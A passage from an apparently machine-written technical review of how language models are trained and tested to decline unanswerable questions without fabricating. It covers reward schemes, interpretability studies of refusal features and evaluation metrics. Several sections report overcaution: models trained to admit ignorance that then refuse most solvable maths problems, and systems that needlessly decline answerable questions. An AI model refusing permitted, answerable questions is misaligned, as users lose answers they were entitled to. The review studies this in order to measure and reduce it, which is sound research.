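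On questions that require facts from several documents, this training cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with standard reinforcement learning. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On six other kinds of question, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC just under 0.7 in both tests. This model suits a fail-closed system because the same confidence figures work with any threshold, but a strict threshold would still withhold many right answers.

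### Training on problems that always have answers

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems because software can check the results. Nearly all of these problems have answers, so the model gets little practice in recognising the ones that don't. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four small models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning on about 40,000 solvable problems, and 8% afterwards.

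The researchers then had o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. The model being trained earned 1 point for replying "I don't know" to these and for solving the others. Altering 10% of the training problems raised that model's refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems from 8% to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the altered problems were unsuitable, often because they still had answers, so training sometimes rewarded refusing a solvable problem.

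The same model also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, although its training contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment can't show how often the model would also decline answerable factual questions.

Another complication is that each of their training questions ended with an instruction to say "I don't know" if appropriate. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether such training carries over to questions without the instruction. Only half of the training prompts included it. When the researchers left it out of the test, the model correctly declined none of the unanswerable questions. An operator using a model trained this way should therefore keep the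 instruction in the system prompt and test what happens if it is missing.

Reasoning training may also teach a model to keep going after it has found a reason to stop. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models often identify a missing fact early and then carry on. They also compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, and the reasoning models had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They attribute this to reasoning training, although the paired models may differ in other ways.

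Their remedy is to reward efficient reasoning. For a written chain of $n$ sentences in which sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5+0.5a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a model notices the gap in sentence 5. If it abstains after 20 sentences, it earns 0.625 points, but if it abstains after 6, it earns about 0.92. A separate model marks where the gap first appears.

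The researchers trained three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, 60% of which were unanswerable. After training, the models declined to answer unanswerable questions 17.5 percentage points more often on average (the paper's summary gives 14.7%), and their written reasoning was 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simpler reward that penalised all long reasoning.

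A third reward, which ignored length, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from including unanswerable questions in the training data. The clearest benefit of the efficiency reward is a similar result with less computation. Nobody has yet shown that the efficiency reward works on models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

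### Learning to decline too much

Training against guessing can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues used their version of R-Tuning to train a model on factual questions. The model had solved 83% of school mathematics problems before this training, but afterwards it declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. It had evidently learned to reply "I don't know" to questions in general. The version trained with a three-way reward declined 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

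*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* identifies two causes of such over-correction. The first is that similar questions can carry opposite labels. If a model can give one minor composer's birthplace but not another's, it is trained to answer one question and decline the other. Because the two questions look nearly the same to the model, it may learn to decline both. The second cause is that the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning. It may learn a fact it lacked at the start but still be trained on the old label, "I don't know".

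Models can also rely on surface cues. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) found that words such as "dangerous" and "explode" drove safety refusals, even in a request for a cake that would "explode with flavor". A model trained to admit ignorance could similarly decline questions just because they contain unfamiliar names or technical terms. Safety training can add to the problem. Son and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge. The models lost many correct answers when the safety training came first, but kept them when it came second.

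A high refusal rate is weak evidence that training has worked. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that further training raised refusals on unanswerable questions about images almost to the maximum, but some of those responses refused and then attempted an answer. A check that only searches for a phrase such as "I can't tell" would count them as abstentions, even though the user still gets a guess.

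The main protection against over-correction is to train on answerable questions that closely resemble the unanswerable ones. If the same loan problem appears with and without the repayment term, the word "loan" no longer predicts the right response, and the model has to check whether the term is given. Developers also have to find the right proportion of unanswerable problems for each model. When Shi and colleagues made half of the training problems unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed above 50%. A smaller mathematics model barely learned to decline with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%.

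Reinforcement learning with a three-way reward avoids outdated labels because it scores the model's current answers. Once the model has learned a fact, answering scores higher than declining. Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels to this reward, which rewarded the model for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer before training began. On the question set used for training, right answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 per 100 questions. They attribute the drop to labels that didn't keep up with what the model had learned.

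## What happens inside a model that answers when it should decline?

A model that fabricates an answer may have no internal signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from ones it can't, or it may have such a signal and answer anyway. Software that gates the model's answers can read the signal if it exists, but otherwise needs evidence from outside the model.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", attention heads can carry information about Jordan from his name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. The last layer's hidden state at that position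 determines the score of every possible next token.

A *feature* is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few patterns chosen from a list of thousands. A *probe*, the small classifier described earlier, can show that the hidden states contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern while it runs, then observe how the output changes.

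### Claude's default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, they asked the model to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Features related to sport raised the scores of words such as "tennis", but a group of features the researchers labelled "can't answer" had a stronger effect, and the model apologised and declined.

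The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch them on. Features for unfamiliar names then strengthen them. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers checked this account by changing the strength of the "known answer" features. When they strengthened them in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". The default of declining seems to come from later training, since without the chat format the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

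The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several of the features that signalled a familiar name for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

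Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore refuses unless something releases the answer, as the fail-closed rule requires. But the release signal is faulty, because recognising a name can be enough to trigger it even when the model doesn't have the requested fact. This fault is most likely to cause fabrications about people and subjects that the model recognises but doesn't know in detail.

This account is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features well beyond their usual levels to get clear effects. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).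 The Karpathy case is good evidence that this kind of error occurs, but it doesn't show how often.

### Recognition in other models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had already reported similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, the film *12 Angry Men* activated the first, and the non-existent *20 Angry Men* activated the second.

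Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every one of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model fabricate. It had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but after the feature was strengthened it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. On average, though, this change reduced refusals only slightly, so there is stronger evidence that these features can cause refusals than that they can cause fabrications.

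Strengthening the unknown-name feature also made later attention heads, including those that normally extract facts about the named entity, draw less information from the name. Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the model before chat training, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat-trained model. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing recognition mechanism.

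Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, all of which concerned events after its training data ended. Kazei found features that marked refusals but none that marked fabrications, and concluded that this model answers by default. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on later training, so a developer can't assume that a new model will decline by default as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

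A model that starts to refuse may also still go on to answer. Kazei steered Qwen towards refusing 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. Of the replies, 97% opened with typical refusal wording, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended up as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state had about the same effect.

Steering in the opposite direction turned 77% of a set of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. Suppressing refusal mostly produced fabrications, so the model had been withholding few correct answers.

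Steering is also too imprecise for controlling when a model declines to answer. Itai and colleagues found patterns in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. The three patterns overlap, so strengthening one also affected abstention for the other reasons. It also made the model decline more answerable questions.

### The commit-abstain circuit

If a model has a signal that a question is unanswerable, why does it still answer? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the model responsible. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens, which they counted as beginning an answer. Before the model writes anything, they compare the best-scoring token of each kind:

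$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}(x)$ is the score of the strongest answering token for question $x$ and $z_{a^*}(x)$ is the score of the strongest abstaining one. If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. Each extra point makes the answering token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the abstaining one. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made an answer's opening token about 26 times as likely as an abstention's.

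The researchers measured the margin in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer, and MuSiQue includes questions that need several linked facts, with a supporting document removed. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

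Margins were usually higher for answerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Yet on average 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these cases as a failure of control, in which the model has a signal that the question is unanswerable but commits to an answer anyway. The AUROC alone doesn't establish that, because it describes the questions as a group, and the model may have had no useful signal for some of the 27%.

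The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP, so the researchers could look for the parts that mattered most. They attached an adjustable dial to each part and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to turn every dial up and once with added pressure to turn every dial down. A part belonged to the circuit if its dial resisted the pressure. The circuit made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model, with a median of 5.2%.

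Parts of the model that promote an answer tend to come in earlier layers than parts that promote abstention. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, more than twice as many answer-promoting parts as abstention-promoting parts had appeared. Even on questions where the model eventually abstained, the margin between answering and abstaining moved towards an answer for the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. When the model wrongly committed to an answer, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the correction that followed was too small to make the model abstain.

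Removing the answer-promoting parts made the models abstain less often. 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering, while only 3.4% changed the other way, and the mean AUROC fell by 0.17. The answer-promoting parts therefore also carry much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried amplifying each group by up to three times. They also trained a small "policy" network to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer. The table shows average error rates. Its starting rate for unanswerable questions is 29.6%, slightly above the 27% in the basic measurement.

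| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Trained policy | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplification mostly trades false abstentions against answers to unanswerable questions, as moving a threshold would, whereas the policy reduces both. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin, and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The paper doesn't report how often the policy answered unanswerable questions, but its accuracy and false-abstention rate imply about 24.5% if the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. On that assumption, most of the improvement came from fewer false abstentions.

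A network that read the same number of parts chosen at random did no better than the margin, so the circuit contains useful information. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses full hidden states, averaged about 79% on the same test, two points behind the policy. Some of the 12.2 points may also come from tuning, because the policy's threshold was fitted to labelled questions while the margin's was fixed at zero. The average gain was 6.9 points on two sets of questions absent from training, in tests that included two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

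### Reasoning models that notice and continue

The margin is less informative for a model that writes out its reasoning first, since the decision to abstain may come thousands of tokens later. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested whether the hidden states of five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, indicate that a mathematics problem is flawed even when the model goes on to answer it. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

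The models failed either by inventing the missing detail, such as a delivery charge of $9.99 that the problem never mentioned, or by repeating the same reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens, as in a problem that used the symbol ⊗ without defining it. When the researchers interrupted this repetition and demanded an answer, the models replied "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases.

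By the end of the models' reasoning, a probe of their hidden states could usually distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones with more than 80% accuracy. The models could also often explain correctly why a problem was unsolvable, but the prompt for that test included the fact that it was unsolvable. The probe result is therefore better evidence that the models registered the flaw without being told.

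The researchers used the probe to estimate, at the end of each stretch of reasoning, how likely the problem was to be unanswerable. If the estimate was high enough, the software inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to stop if information was missing. This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on unsolvable problems from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 62% to 61%. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction made the Llama model invent answers more often, so a system that interrupts a model also has to direct it to abstain.

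Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a model detects missing information separately from how often it abstains. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems, some of which had missing facts. After training, the model detected the gap in 77.8% of incomplete problems but abstained on only 63.6%, so in at least 14% it detected the gap and answered anyway. In up to another 22%, it answered without detecting the gap, so abstaining every time it detected one would still have left many fabrications.

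Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to write a verdict on whether the problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict is no. Models trained this way abstained almost every time they noticed a gap. The format also suits a fail-closed system because ordinary software can read the verdict and block any answer after a "no". *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) similarly trains a single model to choose between checking a question's validity and answering it.

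### How good is the signal?

Probe results can overstate how well a model's internal signal distinguishes unanswerable questions. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested probes on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and they identified unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87, because many of the unanswerable ones were philosophical and used different vocabulary.

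Wagner then used real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on a false premise. Wording was a much weaker clue there, scoring 0.59. Methods that read hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.78, while the models' confidence in their answers was close to useless, at 0.49 to 0.58. Instructing a model to check premises made it challenge sound ones as well as false ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified. The internal signal is therefore useful but far from reliable on natural questions.

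A gate also needs separate checks for whether a question is answerable and whether the answer is right. Wagner capped the share of unanswerable questions answered at 15% and the share of answerable questions answered wrongly at 50%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a gate with two thresholds met both limits while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence.

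Some fabrications produce hardly any internal signal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so the model recalls the city much as it would recall a true fact about him. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change meant the answer depended on associations with the name.

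On Llama 3 8B, detectors scored an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on fabrications that depended on the name, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other fabrications. Training the model to refuse worked on 33% of the name-dependent fabrications and 82% of the others. Name-dependent fabrications made up about 30% of all fabrications about the most popular subjects, but about 1% of those about the least popular. This is the same weakness as in the Karpathy example, where familiarity led to a wrong answer. Results on invented names, which are easy to construct and detect, will therefore overstate how well a gate based on hidden states would work on the subjects people ask about most.

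These experiments are good evidence that models sometimes fabricate even though they contain a usable warning. They don't show what share of fabrications in the leading models of late 2026 are of this kind. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the models whose internals the researchers examined had at most 35 billion parameters. Most of the questions had short answers, and several measurements covered only the moment before the first token, so the findings may not apply to fabrications that appear halfway through a long report. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, and describe their circuit as a partial account.

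A developer with access to a model's internals should still use a probe, because it takes little compute and can catch errors that aren't apparent from the model's wording. Customers who reach a model only through its provider's service usually can't read its hidden states. Even developers can't rely on a probe to catch "Obama was born in Chicago", but a gate that required a source for his birthplace would find one that gives Honolulu and withhold the answer.

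## What evidence would show that fabrication fell without needless refusal?

Any gate that blocks answers will reduce fabrication, even if it blocks them at random. To show that a policy does better than random blocking, a developer needs questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable and a count of what the system did with each kind. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 questions.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined |
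|---|---|---|---|
| 600 answerable questions | 450 | 60 | 90 |
| 400 unanswerable questions | not possible | 40 | 360 |

Here, a definite answer to an unanswerable question always counts as wrong, and correcting a false premise counts as declining. All the usual measures come from these five numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (450 + 60 + 40) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Selective risk | (60 + 40) / 550 | 18% |
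| Abstention recall (unanswerable questions declined) | 360 / 400 | 90% |
| Abstention precision (refusals that were justified) | 360 / 450 | 80% |
| Answerable questions declined | 90 / 600 | 15% |

Papers define abstention recall differently. Kirichenko and colleagues calculate it as in the table. Wen and colleagues also count the 60 wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, which lowers recall to 360 out of 460, or 78%.

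The last row overstates needless refusals, because the system might have got some of those 90 questions wrong. Suppose the developer makes it answer them and 54 of the answers are right. Then 54 of the refusals were needless (9% of the answerable questions), and the other 36 prevented errors.

A system that refuses every question fabricates nothing and has an abstention recall of 100%. It would get a perfect score on one test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), because all 100 questions in that test call for abstention. A separate 50-question test includes answerable questions, and the paper's method declined 10% of those on two of the three models.

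### Comparing systems at equal coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk, the share of errors among the answers a system gives, changes as the system answers more or fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The table shows assumed figures for selective risk when software uses a realistic confidence score to withhold some of those answers.

| Coverage | Withheld at random | Withheld by confidence | Perfect ranking |
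|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 7% | 0% |

Suppose a new policy answers 60% of the questions with a selective risk of 15%. It has halved the original error rate, but a plain confidence threshold would have reached 12% at the same coverage. A single point on the curve can't show that the threshold does better.

The area under the curve summarises all coverage levels in one number:

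$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

where $r(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$. Lower is better. In this example the area is 0.30 for random withholding and about 0.05 for a perfect ranking. The average includes coverage levels that nobody would use, so an operator with a fixed error limit may prefer to know the highest coverage that stays within it.

A model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage level (the share of questions it answers), so there is no curve showing how its error rate changes with coverage. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. The researchers therefore adjust the confidence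 threshold on a comparison system until it answers the same share of questions as the trained model, then compare error rates.

Training can also change the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with the formula

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_0$ is the original error rate, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers corrected per question answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. In the example, the policy's 15% could come from declining 400 questions of which the model had got 210 wrong, with no change to the other answers. It could also come from correcting 60 answers and declining only 150 that were wrong. The second policy is worse at choosing when to abstain, although its error rate is the same. When Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to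 the three-way reward described earlier, its advantage over a strong confidence filter came almost entirely from better answers.

### A hallucination rate that can mislead

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a widely quoted test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 factual questions, and its main score, the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

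Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero but count towards the total number of questions. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the index suits uses where an error does only moderate harm. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original comparison.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. This rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers users will see, because that also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly.

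| Per 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 800, 100, 100 | 300, 140, 560 |
| Omniscience Index | 70 | 16 |
| Wrong / not answered correctly | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong / answers given | 11% | 32% |
| Wrong / all questions | 10% | 14% |

Model B gives more wrong answers, and each answer it gives is almost three times as likely to be wrong, even though the test's hallucination rate makes it look much safer. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 460 of the questions it had declined and nothing else changed, its rate would rise from 20% to 58% with no additional fabrications.

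Papers use the name "hallucination rate" for both of the measures in the last two rows of the table. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given, while Zhang and colleagues divide it by the number of all questions. Readers therefore need to know the denominators before comparing two rates. If papers published the numbers of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers, anyone could calculate all three measures.

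The Omniscience questions all have answers, so the test can't show whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. It also doesn't measure whether a model could have answered the questions it declined.

### Designing a convincing test

The fairest comparison puts the same questions to the same model with and without the policy, and keeps everything else the same, including the wording of the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. A developer who introduced a gate and such a line together could easily mistake the line's effect for the gate's. Testing a third version, with the new line but no gate, would separate the two effects.

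The unanswerable questions in a test should resemble the answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by copying mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. This keeps the subject the same, but a system could pass by detecting that the problem is unusually short. Deleting only one necessary fact would make a harder test. Wagner's check, a classifier given only the words of the questions, can reveal whether such clues remain.

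For questions about documents, a developer can keep the question fixed and change the evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested the same questions with supporting passages, with some of those passages replaced, with no passage containing the answer, and with a passage edited to support a false answer. Small models told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading. Testing only with missing evidence would have made the instruction seem almost perfectly effective.

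The questions should also be new to the model and to whoever tuned the policy. Moon could check for overlap because the models' developers had published their training data, and leaving out 86 overlapping questions did not change the conclusions. Most companies don't publish their training data, so a tester has to write new questions. These should differ in kind from the ones used to set the threshold. At a stated threshold of 0.75, a confidence filter that Moon had calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse on PopQA than the added line did.

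The prompt should state the penalty for an error, as an open rubric does, and the tester should vary the penalty to see whether the system responds. A system is inconsistent if it declines a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one. Without the added line, one of Moon's models was inconsistent on as many as 40% of questions. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed average abstention by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is adjusting to the penalty.

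Finally, the tester has to find out which declined questions the system could have answered. If a gate withholds drafts, the developer can save and grade them. If the model itself declines, the tester can require a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did. Some of those guesses will be right by luck, and a new prompt can change what the model says, so it is safer to ask several times and count a refusal as needless only if most of the answers are right. For a database system that never writes a draft, a person has to check whether the data held the answer.

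Setiawan's measure of needless refusal sensibly counts refusals only among questions the model can answer, but it identifies those questions by running the model with supporting passages and an instruction to abstain when unsure. Any question the model needlessly declines in that run is left out of the count, so the measure is always zero when the model is tested with the same instruction and passages. Identifying answerable questions from a run in which the model had to answer would avoid this problem.

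### How many questions are enough?

If a system fabricates on a share $p$ of unanswerable questions, the chance of seeing no fabrications in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly $3/n$. For 300 questions the bound is 0.99%, consistent with the 299 error-free answers needed earlier to certify a 1% limit. For 50 questions it is almost 6%. A single fabrication in 300 questions raises the bound to about 1.6%.

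*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, recommends the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, but only after checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders notice only half of all fabrications, finding none in 300 questions puts the upper bound on the fabrication rate at 2%. The questions must also be independent, because 300 variations on ten templates may provide little more evidence than ten questions would.

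Needless refusals are usually more common than fabrications in a fail-closed system, and measuring them takes a separate sample of answerable questions. If the rate of needless refusal is about 5%, a tester needs about 460 questions to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, and about 1,800 to estimate it to within 1 point.

Comparing two versions on the same questions makes better use of a sample, because only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose that, among 300 unanswerable questions, a policy stops 20 fabrications and introduces 2. If the policy had no real effect, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tests. By contrast, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports that its method cut one model's rate from 6% to 4% on 50 questions, a difference of one answer. In their SimpleQA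 experiment, Kalai and colleagues randomly swapped the two versions' scores, question by question, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Grading the replies

Limited answers are hard to score as simply right, wrong or declined. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. They count a reply of "25" as partly correct. Their hallucination rate divides wrong answers by a total that includes partly correct ones, so a model can lower its rate by replacing wrong answers with vaguer true ones. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention more broadly, and some of the same replies would count as abstentions under their definition.

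Graders should judge separately whether each reply contains a false or unsupported definite statement and whether it gives the user enough to act on. They shouldn't know which version of the system wrote the reply, so the tester should first reword or remove fixed phrases that would reveal it, such as "I could not verify this". When the system asks for missing information, the tester should supply it and grade the final answer, to check that the question wasn't just a delayed refusal.

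Most tests are too large for people to grade, so another language model does it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the result. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, the grader will on average report

$$\hat p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $q_1$ is the share of correct answers it accepts and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. They use the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a policy raised the true share of correct answers from 60% to 95%, this grader would report a rise from 66% to 87%. If only 1% of released answers were wrong, it would report 10.6%, nearly all of it false alarms.

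Solving the formula for $\theta$ corrects the bias:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

People have to grade a sample of replies to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$. In one example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the 95% interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-graded replies. That interval is precise enough to detect a large improvement but far too imprecise to confirm a fabrication rate of 1%. For rates that low, people need to check the released answers directly.

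The correction can also fail if the grader is better at judging one version's replies than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying the same correction to both models' biology answers produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A fail-closed policy changes the style of replies as well as their content, so a tester should have people grade a sample from each version.

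In Moon's study, two of the seven main results changed when a simpler program that matched phrases replaced a language model as the grader. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the model agreed with human-checked labels 97% of the time, while the program agreed 84% of the time. The 97% figure comes only from replies to the original prompt, not from those written with the extra line.

### What a question set misses

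hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) suggests starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. This makes good use of a small test, but real users may ask far fewer unanswerable ones. Suppose a system declines 90% of unanswerable questions and needlessly declines 9% of answerable ones. In a balanced test, 91% of its refusals are justified. If only 5% of real questions are unanswerable, the figure falls to about 34%, and most people who get a refusal should have had an answer. The sample of recent questions that an operator labels for recalibration would also show the real share.

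Users may rephrase a question until they get an answer. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of producing a fabrication, five attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, so testers should try several rewordings of each unanswerable question and count the question as a failure if any rewording produces a fabrication. A single-attempt count is still useful, but it describes only users who accept the first refusal.

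Some users who get a refusal will look for an answer elsewhere. If 100 people get a refusal, 50 of them turn to a source that is wrong 40% of the time, and they believe what they find, 20 end up misinformed. A test that grades only the system's own replies misses this harm. An operator could measure it by randomly assigning users to the two versions of the system and later checking what they believe or did, although that is expensive and may be hard to justify ethically for medical questions.

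The grader misses some errors for the same reason the gate did. If both are language models trained on similar text, they may accept the same popular misconception, and the test won't count it as a fabrication. The same thing happens if both rely on the same outdated document. People should therefore check some of the answers that passed, as well as those the grader flagged, against sources the system didn't have.

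### Results that would count against the policy

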